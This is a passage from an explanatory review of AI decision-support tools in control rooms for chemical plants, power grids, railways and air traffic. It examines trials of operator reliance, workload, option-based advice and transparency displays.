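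The rule catches settings that are worse according to the diagram, but not a poor setting inside the range. A value of 4.1 would pass, although it would barely raise the pressure. The rule also can't correct a wrong range. If the flow meter gave a false reading, both models would use it, and their agreement would be weak evidence that either was right.

*Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes an earlier system that also combines explicit knowledge with trial and error. A planner uses engineers' knowledge of a plant, and a reinforcement-learning agent tries out procedures on a simulator. The operator then decides whether to adopt the result, with the help of an explanation of why it is valid. The operator also makes the final decision in the formaldehyde plant. The button beside the recommendation only acknowledges it, and the operator still has to change the setting,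 which puts the tool at level 4 on the ten-level scale.

### Did the tool help?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested the tool with 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. 25 used the tool and 23 worked without it. Both groups had written procedures on screen, so even those without the tool were reasonably well equipped. These appear to be two of the four groups in the 92-person experiment described earlier. If so, the team's papers are several analyses of one experiment rather than independent tests.

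The table gives the average times for the 21 people in each group whose performance data the researchers analysed. The first action is usually the switch from automatic to manual control, and the main adjustment is the change of setting that should correct the problem. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

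| Fault | Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control failure | First action | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| | Main adjustment | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Supply failure | First action | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| | Main adjustment | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Cooling failure | First action | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| | Main adjustment | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

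Participants with the tool took their first action much sooner in the two tank scenarios. They also performed better overall in those scenarios, although the result for the supply failure was borderline (p = 0.05). In the cooling failure, which caused the alarm flood, none of the differences was significant.

"Overall performance" is mostly another measure of speed, because the researchers rated the fastest quarter of recoveries optimal, the next quarter good and the rest poor. The tool's early warnings, rather than its choice of action, may also explain some of the speed.

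Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analysed the same comparison in more detail, using eye tracking, smartwatches and control-system logs. They found that participants with the tool were also more accurate and opened fewer plant diagrams. But in these scenarios the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. Faster responses are still valuable if they leave a margin for error.

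The analysis also suggests why the tool helped less with the cooling failure. The agent's recommended setting rose and fell repeatedly to keep the reactor at the right temperature, so participants had to keep making adjustments while also attending to alarms. Their settings departed further from the recommendations than in the tank scenarios, and they reported a higher workload. The agent had learned to control the reactor without allowing for the time a person takes to read a number and enter it. Abbas and colleagues conclude that future versions should account for this delay.

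### Awareness and workload

The researchers measured awareness with SPAM, in which participants answer questions during the task, and SART, in which they rate themselves afterwards. The SPAM questions covered what was happening, what participants planned to do and what results they expected. Participants with the tool scored significantly lower overall on SPAM, but none of the ten SART ratings differed significantly, so their self-ratings did not reflect their lower awareness.

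Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that participants relied too much on the tool. People who work through a written procedure take longer, but they learn more about the fault. However, Abbas and colleagues found that participants whose settings were closer to the agent's recommendations tended to have higher SPAM scores. If following the advice reduced awareness, the opposite would be more likely. Perhaps the more capable participants both kept better track of the plant and carried out the advice more accurately. A correlation can't show which explanation is right, but this one makes over-reliance less certain.

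Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract and conclusion that the tool increased awareness, but they report a decrease in their results and discussion. The detailed results from both papers support the decrease.

The evidence also does not support the claim that the tool reduced workload, though it suggests that the tool made the work less frustrating. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in the overall NASA-TLX workload score, with p-values of 0.59 and 0.21 on two different tests. Of the six ratings that make up the score, only frustration was significantly lower with the tool. With six comparisons, chance could produce at least one such result up to about a quarter of the time. They also cite a lower heart rate, but that result was borderline, came from only 31 people and did not allow for differences in their normal heart rates.

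### How participants used the advice

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's suggestions. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they didn't have time for the full procedure. Several did not notice a suggestion straight away, and others skipped crucial steps and failed to solve the problem.

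The recommendations also overlapped with the procedures. Participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought that the two conflicted, and some then stopped using the AI. The tool's shorter list may have contributed, since a person comparing it with the full procedure has to work out whether a missing step is unnecessary or still to come. Because some people in the group with the tool mostly ignored it, the group's average results show the effect of offering the advice, which may differ considerably from the effect of following it.

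Abbas and colleagues looked more closely at six participants who had the tool. The one with the most industry experience relied on the written procedures, and the one with the least relied on the AI. Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but if experienced operators generally prefer their procedures, a test on students will overstate how much operators would use the tool.

More advanced support did not necessarily seem more helpful to participants either. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) compared ratings from all four groups in the larger experiment in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. Participants with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated their procedural support slightly higher on average than the other groups did, including the group with AI. Each person used only one version, so nobody compared paper with AI directly.

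Simple features of the display also caused trouble. One participant trying to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button instead, because both buttons were blue. During the cooling failure, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them ignored the other alarms. Better advice may not help much if operators still respond to everything else on the screen.

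### Predicting failure and stepping in

Abbas and colleagues propose extending the tool so that it also monitors the operator. The extended version uses a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved condition from a sequence of observations. Here the observations are plant readings, alarms and the operator's actions, and the unobserved condition is whether the operator is heading for failure. If the model predicted a failure, the tool could alert a supervisor or offer to take over the adjustments once the operator approved. Offering to take over would raise the system to level 5.

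The researchers report 95.8% accuracy for the cooling failure, with some warnings well before the participant failed. But they worked out which of the model's three conditions meant failure by comparing its output with the known results. The figure therefore measures how well the model fits these participants, and accuracy may be lower for new ones. The researchers also have not tested whether stepping in would help.

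### What the simulation leaves untested

The students had about an hour of training and another hour for the three scenarios. Experienced operators know their plant much better, so they might gain less from a diagnosis they could make themselves, or they might spot an unsuitable recommendation that a student would accept. They also work long shifts in which faults are rare, whereas the students knew that something was about to go wrong.

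The plant model represented the physics of the methanol tank, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered a model of the whole process infeasible within their project. They built a smaller model specifically for the cooling failure. A real plant can have faults that its designers haven't prepared for. The researchers acknowledge that modelling an entire plant in the same detail would be difficult and slow, and that a more general model might give vaguer advice.

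The test was also easier than industrial use would be, because the tool's equations came from the same description of the process as the simulator's. In a real plant, valves stick, sensors drift and equipment changes with age, so a model that fits a simulator well may need frequent correction to keep fitting the plant.

The main limitation is that the researchers treated the agent's recommendations as essentially optimal, so a participant who followed them closely was doing the right thing. The experiment can test whether people benefit from good advice, but not whether they would notice bad advice. To test that, researchers would have to give operators some plausible but wrong recommendations, such as a setting of 5.6 when the real fault is in the flow meter.

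## Offering several options and letting the operator steer

The formaldehyde tool gives operators one value for each setting. If they doubt it, they have to go back to the written procedure or work out a value themselves. Software can instead offer a ranked list, or a set of different options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Some newer designs also let operators add their own conditions, then search again.

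### Three forms of advice

When the software recommends a single action, the operator only has to judge whether that action is good enough. This is quick, but the operator doesn't see the alternatives that the software evaluated. A ranked list gives the operator something to fall back on if the first choice is impractical. To rank the options, however, the software needs a measure of how much each advantage matters.

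Suppose a power grid operator can relieve an overloaded line in three ways. For each plan, the table gives the highest load on any line, as a percentage of its limit, and the number of switches that staff must operate. The software scores each plan by adding this load to a penalty for each switch, and lists the plan with the lowest total first.

| Plan | Highest load | Switches | Total, penalty of 1 | Total, penalty of 2 | Total, penalty of 4 |
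|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 6 | 94 | 100 | 112 |
| B | 94% | 2 | 96 | 98 | 102 |
| C | 99% | 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Each plan ranks first under one of the penalties. An operator who sees only the ranking can't tell that the order depends on a number a developer chose.

Software that offers several options can show the line loads and switching for each one separately, without combining them into a single score. The operator then has to decide how much extra switching is worth doing to make a line safer. This takes longer, but it lets the operator use information the software lacks, such as whether a repair crew is at one of the substations. Leyli-abadi and colleagues use the term "evaluative AI" for tools that give evidence for and against several options instead of advice to accept or reject. They claim that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, and they give the example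 of GridOptions, a tool in the control room of the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT.

### Congestion on the Dutch grid

Electricity divides among all the available paths, so operators can't send it down a chosen line, and some lines may end up with more than they can safely carry. An overloaded line heats up and expands until automatic equipment disconnects it. Its power then moves to other lines and may overload them too, which in the worst case leads to a blackout.

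Operators therefore run the grid so that it would stay within its limits if any one element failed, a rule known as N−1. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts and are each carrying 60. Neither is overloaded, but the grid is already congested under the N−1 rule because if one line failed, the other would have to carry 120.

One remedy is to pay power stations to change their output, and another is to change the grid's layout. Lines meet at a substation on metal conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, so the power takes different paths. This costs almost nothing, but it is hard to know which substations to split.

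*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch grid where many solar parks want to connect. If each substation had ten possible layouts, there would be a billion combinations for every hour of the day. The tool considers only combinations with at most three open couplers, which would leave about 64,000 in this example.

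### Finding options that are good and different

TenneT's operators check the next day's forecasts in the evening and can wait about an hour for advice. GridOptions works through the combinations in several steps:

1. It estimates the load on every line for each layout and each period of the day, both in normal conditions and after each possible failure. A simplified form of the physics makes this fast enough.
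2. It keeps the layouts that stay safe for the longest unbroken periods, and makes sure that it has enough of them for every part of the day.
3. It joins layouts into strategies, each of which specifies the layout for every period. Moving to a new layout has a cost in switching, and staying with the old one may have a cost in higher loads. The software finds the cheapest route through the day.
4. It repeats the third step with many random sets of weights, because different weights favour different strategies, as in the table above.
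5. It groups the strategies by the substations they change and takes a few from each group, including the best on each objective and the best on average.
6. It recalculates the loads for the selected strategies with the full physics, using the same simulator that operators use in their normal work.

The fifth step keeps the options different from one another. Without it, the best 25 strategies might all switch the same two substations at slightly different times, and a fault at one of those substations would rule out the whole list. There are usually four or five groups, which yield 20 to 30 strategies a day.

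The first version uses search and optimisation, and its developers list machine learning as a possible way to speed it up. Random weights are easy to program, but the software can miss good strategies unless it tries a great many of them. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) has since presented two alternatives, one of which checks every possibility.

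A strategy can also look good in the calculation even though no operator would use it. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed grid layouts and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers then turned the answers into rules for the software. This lets operators influence the advice, but only while the tool is being designed.

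### What TenneT's operators see

The main screen is a table with a block of rows for each strategy and a column for each period of the day. The rows show the highest load in normal conditions, the highest load after a single failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red cells mark values above a warning level. An operator can see, for example, that a strategy removes the afternoon overload but requires switching two substations in the morning. Other screens list the load on each line and show the position of every switch.

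Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies can often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%. They also found that a new set of strategies every day would be too much for operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they use it. The calculations also took too long. TenneT therefore first deployed the tool with a fixed shortlist, so operators chose among strategies they already knew. Each day the software tested these strategies against the new forecast, and the developers updated the list perhaps once a month after going through new candidates with the operators.

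Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, all senior operators. Four operators completed all 11 small tasks unaided, and the other four finished them with some help. Trust averaged 69 out of 100, which the researchers call moderate.

Three of the operators then used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. The researchers analysed the recordings with the Joint Control Framework, which charts what people and software perceive, decide and do over time. It places each step on one of six levels, rising from physical equipment through plans, values and goals to the overall view of the situation. As the designers intended, all three operators looked at the normal layout first, found the congested hours and the overloaded lines, and only then opened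 the alternatives. This order gives operators a chance to form their own view of the problem before they see a solution.

The three operators gave the tool a usability score of 92 out of 100 and a workload score of zero. The researchers had picked two of them because they did so well in the first test, and nobody was under time pressure, so the workload score is weak evidence of how demanding the tool would be on a busy evening.

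### TenneT's design for working with the software

Operators can sort and filter the strategies in GridOptions, but they can't tell the software to leave a substation alone and search again. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a version that would let them do this.

The researchers held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators thought aloud as they worked. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how reliable the forecast was. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but the weather is uncertain, and the forecast improves as their time runs out. The researchers therefore designed a different pattern of work for each period.

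| | Real time | Within the day | Day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Aim | One plan to use at once | A set of staggered plans | Sets of plans for different scenarios |
| Operator's task | Limit the search, choose a plan and carry it out | Set priorities, build up the plans and judge them | Identify where and why congestion may occur |
| Software's task | Search quickly | Search within the operator's conditions | Search across several forecasts |

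The pattern for planning within the day shows best how operators would steer the software. Suppose the forecast shows an overload in the afternoon:

1. The software shows the expected congestion and a first set of strategies. The operator notices that most of the effective ones use the same layout at one substation.
2. The operator fixes that layout and asks for the best change at a second substation. The software searches again and makes a recommendation.
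3. Some congestion remains. The operator accepts the second change, fixes both substations, and asks for a further step in case the forecast is wrong. The software shows the results for two scenarios.
4. The operator adopts the plans as a staggered set, so that later steps are ready if conditions get worse. The operator also tells the software to repeat the calculation as new forecasts arrive and to give an alert if the plans stop working well enough.

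Fixing some substations makes the search much smaller. In the earlier example with ten layouts per substation, once the operator has fixed two substations, only 63 possible changes remain at the other seven. The operator also understands each step before adding the next. However, the best combination of three changes may not include the substation that the operator fixed first, in which case the software would not find it.

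When an unplanned outage occurs in real time, the operator checks the existing plans, then restricts the search to one region and to less than five minutes. The results still show trade-offs, but the operator aims to settle on one plan quickly. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes an earlier design that also offers several actions in real time and predicts the likely outcome of each.

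A day ahead, the operator picks two differing forecasts from several and asks for strategies for each. The software then tests each forecast's strategies against the other forecast. A strategy that works under both forecasts may be a better choice than the best strategy for either one alone.

Koster and colleagues also drew a screen for all three periods, with a timeline of expected congestion above the operator's saved strategies and a record of past searches. They based their designs on two think-aloud sessions and did not run a performance trial, so nobody knows whether operators would make better decisions with these designs or how many searches they would have time for.

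### Dispatching trains in Germany

Train dispatchers have less time than grid planners. If a fast train is stuck behind a slow one, the dispatcher can let the fast one overtake at the next station, but the slow train may then miss its slot at a junction and delay a third train. Ten trains approaching a junction could pass through it in 3.6 million different orders. Most would be absurd, but a dispatcher can consider only a handful.

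DB InfraGO, the company that runs most of Germany's rail network, has been piloting an assistant called ADA-PMB since 2020. Deutsche Bahn's *ADA-PMB & KI Dispo* (2024) attributes the pilot to heavy workload under time pressure, staff shortages and the loss of experienced people.

*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes software that takes a snapshot of the trains, tracks and closures in one area and lists the possible routes and speeds for each train. It then looks for the combination with the least total delay at scheduled stops, taking train priorities into account. Looking 20 minutes ahead is often enough, because too much can change after that.

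The software stops after 60 seconds, usually before proving that its plan is the best. But it can calculate a limit that no plan could beat. If the best plan so far has 100 minutes of total delay, and no plan could have less than 92, the gap is 8%. ADA-PMB uses a plan only if the gap is 10% or less.

This measure is one reason DB InfraGO chose optimisation over machine learning. The company must treat competing train operators equally, and it is hard to show that a neural network does so. Machine learning has a smaller role in ADA-PMB, where it suggests speeds that the optimiser might try first. According to Richta (2025), this improves performance by up to about 10%.

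Dispatchers receive individual recommendations, such as letting one train overtake another or changing a train's track. Each one lists the trains, the place and the time left to act. But the recommendations are parts of one plan for the whole area. If a dispatcher rejects one, the others may not be the best choice until the software has calculated a new plan. Dispatchers can give a thumbs up or down, but this is anonymous feedback for the developers and does not change the next plan.

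During the pilot, the recommendations have appeared in a separate window. The dispatcher reads one, finds the same trains on the main screen, decides whether the advice makes sense, and phones the signaller who controls that section of track. Zieger and Richta report that because of this procedure, dispatchers do not carry out some recommendations, especially when there are many conflicts at once, which is when they most need the advice.

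DB InfraGO plans to put the recommendations on the main screen with buttons to accept or reject them. An accepted recommendation would go straight to the signaller, who could also accept or reject it. The signaller and the person who first accepted it would need to talk only if they disagreed. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* gives the end of 2027 as the target date.

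### What the railway pilot measured

Richta, who heads the group responsible for ADA-PMB, reports results around Frankfurt for one type of advice, the order in which trains should join a shared track. Dispatchers followed this advice 7,183 times and did not follow it 3,048 times, an acceptance rate of about 70%. Trains that ran as the software had proposed gained about 100 seconds on average against the timetable. The effect varied widely by location and was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station.

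This was not a controlled trial, and the acceptance rate has the limits described earlier. Dispatchers may also have followed the advice mainly in simpler situations, where trains would have recovered time anyway. To find out how much the advice helped, DB InfraGO could hide it at random times and compare delays with and without it.

There is little other research to compare this with. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, reviewed studies of control rooms in general to draw lessons for railways. Of the 25 studies they analysed in depth, only two were about railways. They found that researchers often mention trust but seldom measure it rigorously, and that few involve operators throughout a project. Only three of the studies covered situation awareness, trust and explanations together, and two of those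 came from the formaldehyde experiment.

*Charting the landscape of rail human factors and automation* (2025) had a wider scope, including train drivers, and found 65 studies since 2000. About a third were simulation experiments. According to the review, researchers pursue scattered goals and assess their systems in different ways, which makes the results hard to combine.

### Adjusting the rules instead of the plan

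Operators can also steer software by changing its rules. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two modes that railways are exploring. In one, the software reschedules trains by itself, and supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as train priorities or the delay that triggers a change. In the other, people and software both propose solutions and check each other's. Changing a setting takes less effort than reviewing every decision, but it affects many trains at once, and the supervisor may not foresee all the consequences.

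Ließner, Renold and colleagues (2026), in *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland*, used Flatland, an open-source railway simulator, to try out a system designed for this kind of steering. Trains reserve track a short time ahead, and fixed rules settle competing claims and prevent any train from waiting forever. A dispatcher could inspect the reasons for a decision and change some of the rules' settings within predefined limits, and the system would record each change.

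In five simulated disruptions, a deliberately simple comparison system ended in deadlock every time, while the new system got all the trains through. Treating individual trains more fairly made traffic as a whole less efficient, so a dispatcher who changed the limit on waiting would be trading one against the other. But no dispatchers took part in the pilot, and the simulation left out real signalling and timetables. The pilot shows that the rules can prevent deadlock, but it did not test how well people would adjust them.

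### Do options reduce over-reliance?

The argument for offering several options is that operators have to compare them instead of simply approving one, and may notice a mistake as they do. Options may also reduce under-reliance, since an operator who dislikes one plan can choose another instead of giving up on the tool.

Neither effect has good evidence. Viebahn and colleagues repeat the claim about GridOptions, but acknowledge that their test included no situations in which the tool gave poorer advice. The test therefore couldn't show whether operators would catch such advice. It also didn't compare GridOptions with a version that gave a single recommendation.

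Offering options may not always help. An operator can pick the first row of a table as automatically as they would press an "accept" button, and a fixed shortlist makes it easy to choose the same favourite every day. All the strategies in GridOptions also depend on the same model of the grid, so if the model wrongly shows a line as available, 25 strategies can be wrong together, and comparing them would not reveal the error. TenneT's proposed day-ahead pattern tests strategies against more than one forecast, so it would help if a forecast were wrong, but not if the model were.

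Comparing options also takes time, as does checking advice. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time an action takes. If a line will disconnect at 14:30 and the switching takes ten minutes, the operator must decide by 14:20. An alert at 14:05 leaves 15 minutes. At two minutes per option, the operator could compare at most seven options, while comparing all 25 would take 50 minutes. The operator may have that much time on the evening before.

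Operators can do some of the comparing in advance. With TenneT's shortlist, they study the strategies when the list changes, and on the day they only need to check which ones suit the forecast. This works when congestion resembles past congestion. After an outage that nobody planned for, the operator may have to judge an unfamiliar plan in a few minutes, however many alternatives the software can show.

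## Showing the operator the reasons and the uncertainty

An operator with a few minutes to judge an unfamiliar plan can check only what the screen shows. If it shows just the recommendation, the operator has to work through the problem again from the raw readings. Designers can also show the system's reasons, forecast and uncertainty, a practice researchers call transparency. But every extra item takes time to read, and some explanations make advice more convincing without making its errors easier to find.

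### What a display can reveal

Researchers often sort this information with the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. An agent is software that pursues a goal with some independence. The model applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) to the operator's understanding of the agent. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing or proposing, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 the outcome it predicts. Designers often add uncertainty at level 3, but a display can show a forecast without showing how uncertain it is.

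In the earlier example, two airliners are flying towards each other, 30 nautical miles apart and two minutes from meeting. Controllers must keep them at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A system might show the following.

| What the display reveals | SAT level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | 1 | Turn flight A left by 25° now |
| The reason | 2 | Flight B is approaching head-on, and flight C blocks a small turn to the right |
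| The expected result | 3 | A and B pass 6.5 miles apart in two minutes |
| The uncertainty | Usually 3 | They pass 5.4 miles apart if the pilot turns 20 seconds late |

A controller who sees only the proposal can't tell that a slow pilot would use up most of the margin.

The model originally covered only what the agent shows the person. A later paper by Chen and colleagues, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, extends it to information that passes in both directions.

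Revealing more of a system does not always make it easier to understand. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, a paper about air traffic controllers (ATCOs), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish transparency, which reveals how a system works, from explainability, which makes its workings and output understandable. A display of a neural network's full algorithm would be transparent, but few controllers could follow it. A message that two flight paths converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes explains a warning without revealing how the software found the conflict. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of explainability also includes the right level of detail and the right timing.

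### Evidence on awareness, workload and performance

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on whether transparency helps people work with automation in safety-critical work. The experiments compared more and less transparent versions of a system. About half had military settings, and eight used the SAT model. The results depended on what participants had to do.

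| Participants' task | Studies | Performance | Workload | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals | 6 | More correct decisions in three studies; mixed response times | No change | Measured in one study, with conflicting results |
| Supervising automation and stepping in | 5 | Tended to improve | Mostly unchanged or lower | Unchanged or better |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mixed |

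The results for judging proposals are the most relevant to decision support. In three studies, people with more transparent systems were better at both accepting correct proposals and rejecting wrong ones. The extra information did not add to their workload, although it slowed their responses in one study.

The evidence on awareness is weaker. Only nine of the 17 studies measured it. One found an improvement when researchers used SAGAT to test what people knew, but not when people rated their own awareness on SART.

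Experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators suggest that where the information appears also matters. In two of their three experiments, the screens showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled. Operators reported lower workload, responded faster to upsets and detected more process deviations. Their awareness ratings improved only in the experiment where messages about equipment failures included the cause.

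In the third experiment, an agent started up a whole plant, and separate displays showed its past and current actions. Operators with these displays detected fewer process deviations and checked less of the plant's information than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that people struggled to watch the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention. The automation was also more extensive than in the first two experiments, so the position of the displays may not fully explain the result.

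Twelve of the 17 studies used non-specialists, typically students or local residents. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and the studies reported their statistics too inconsistently for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues later ran an experiment with specialists. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, they asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance in this setting, but not workload.

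### How sure the system is

An aid that is right 80% of the time may be almost always right in familiar conditions and much less reliable in others. Suppose 50 of 100 recommendations each have a 96% chance of being right, and the other 50 each have a 64% chance. About 20 will be wrong, 2 among the more certain recommendations and 18 among the less certain.

If an AI system makes 100 recommendations and 80% are correct, an operator who has time to check only half of them, and knows only the overall accuracy, would catch about 10 of the 20 errors by checking at random. If about 18 of the errors are in the half with the lowest confidence, an operator who sees the confidence for each recommendation can check that half and catch them, provided that checking always exposes an error.

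*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this idea with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice can stall either the wing or the tail, and the two need nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make the problem worse. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated measure of its confidence.

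Over 28 approaches each, the pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working, which means they were still judging the advice after acting on it.

The experiment supports showing confidence for each case, but such a display, like an alert threshold, depends on accurate probabilities. A confidence figure can also fail to reflect errors in the data, such as a false reading from the formaldehyde plant's flow meter. People may also use accurate figures badly, as McCarley found with the aid that estimated its own certainty.

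### Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the British air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Its researchers are developing agents that could propose clearances (instructions for an aircraft to change height or heading) to controllers. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports how controllers reacted to displays of two agents' reasoning. The controllers watched each agent direct simulated traffic and commented aloud on its behaviour.

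The first agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides only the next clearance. The second, Falcon, uses optimisation to plan the paths of many aircraft together. Both displays listed recent clearances and marked the "relevant aircraft", those that limit what the agent can safely and efficiently do with the aircraft the controller has selected. Controllers already think in terms of relevant aircraft, so they could compare the agent's choice with their own.

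Hawk marks an aircraft as relevant if it might come too close to the selected one. In one case, the controllers disagreed with Hawk's choice to mark an aircraft because a faster one was behind it. The faster one was gaining at only 12 knots, and at that rate a 10-mile gap would take 25 minutes to shrink to the 5-mile minimum. The display let the controllers see that the fault was excessive caution when one aircraft is slowly catching up with another.

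Falcon also displayed its planned paths. It starts with the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the area and finds the aircraft that affect this path. It then finds the aircraft that affect those, and plans for the whole group at once. An aircraft may therefore turn to make room for a second one that is avoiding a third. A controller may have to examine several plans to understand one turn, and even five aircraft form ten pairs that could affect each other.

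The more complete display was harder to interpret. The controllers appreciated seeing Falcon's whole plan for each aircraft, but one said of the display that "it is a lot to interpret". Hawk showed less, but they could usually follow it, and they could look at its past clearances to judge whether it was acting as if it had a plan. The two agents also made decisions differently, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difficulty came from the display.

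Understanding an agent did not always lead the controllers to trust it. Even when they could see which aircraft Hawk was considering, they could not understand why it kept giving headings to a flight that could have gone back to its own navigation. They considered this over-controlling. They also became more negative about an agent each time it failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft.

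Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust even a transparent and safe agent because its work falls short of their professional standards. In such cases the display may be working well, because without it controllers could judge the agent only by its results. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes the project's separate tests of the agents' competence.

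These are preliminary observations from an ongoing study. The paper does not give the number of controllers, and the researchers did not compare the displays with a version that gave no reasons. The controllers only watched, so the sessions did not test whether the displays would help them catch a bad clearance while handling traffic themselves.

### Showing all the safe actions

Hawk's and Falcon's displays help controllers understand what an agent has decided. A solution-space display instead shows the possible actions and marks which are safe. The controller can choose any safe action, whether or not the software recommends it.

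The two airliners flying head-on show how this works. If flight A turns at once and both keep the same speed, the smallest distance between them will be

closest distance = current distance × sin(half the angle of the turn).

When the aircraft are 30 miles apart, a 15° turn by A would bring them within 3.9 miles of each other, which is too close. A 20° turn would keep them at least 5.2 miles apart. The display therefore colours red every heading within about 20° of A's current course. A minute later the aircraft are 15 miles apart, and the red area has grown to about 39° on each side.

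Suppose flight C also rules out right turns of up to 50°. The controller can then see that the recommended left turn of 25° is safe but only 5° from the red area, and that a right turn would have to be more than 50°. If the recommendation fell in the red area, the error would be obvious. But if the display and the recommendation both used the same wrong position for flight C, the display would not reveal the error.

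Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, describe three forms of this display:

- The Solution Space Diagram marks safe and unsafe combinations of heading and speed around the selected aircraft.
- The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks the places along a planned path where a conflict would occur.
- The Travel Space Representation marks where the controller can place one extra turning point, so that the aircraft avoids the conflict and then returns to its route.

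In 2024, the Maastricht centre, which controls high-altitude traffic over part of north-west Europe, introduced a tool into live operations based on the same principle as the Solution Space Diagram. Zou and colleagues report that displays of this kind support controllers effectively but don't necessarily lead them to the most efficient solution. When several aircraft are in the way, the best route may need more than one extra turning point.

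The researchers' own algorithm searches the space of safe actions for routes with several turning points and little delay. In tests on a Dutch sector, the fastest version found a path in under 4 milliseconds on average, so a controller could try a change and see the result almost immediately. The researchers designed the method to be easy to interpret, but did not test this with controllers.

According to Fennedy and colleagues, an earlier European project, MAHALO, compared a plain line showing the recommended heading, a solution-space diagram, and the same diagram with a table of reasons. The added information had no overall effect on controllers' acceptance, agreement or workload, but how closely the advice matched a controller's own way of solving conflicts did have an effect.

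### Detail for training and detail for live work

In *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, Zou and Borst (2025) went further and showed people how a path-planning algorithm searches for a route. They designed six levels of detail and tested them on 40 people with no expertise in such algorithms. More detail generally helped participants understand the algorithm correctly and feel confident about their answers. But some levels confused them, especially when the algorithm did something unexpected. For instance, an efficient search may explore a direction that looks pointless to someone who can see the whole map.

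Participants in this study were asked to understand the algorithm, whereas a controller has to keep aircraft apart. In the head-on example, a controller who spends 60 of the available 120 seconds studying the reasons for a 25° turn will then need a turn of at least 39°. In *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, Zou concludes that time pressure and workload may limit the use of transparency in live operations, and that operators may need less of it as they gain trust or expertise.

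Controllers want explanations for some purposes more than others. Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers to imagine a busy period in which an AI system detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's height. The controllers then considered 11 purposes that an explanation might serve. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted them for learning from the system, or for understanding why it treated two similar conflicts differently. They had less need for explanations when they already agreed with the advice. Most of the purposes for which they most wanted explanations arise away from live traffic, though these findings are opinions from interviews.

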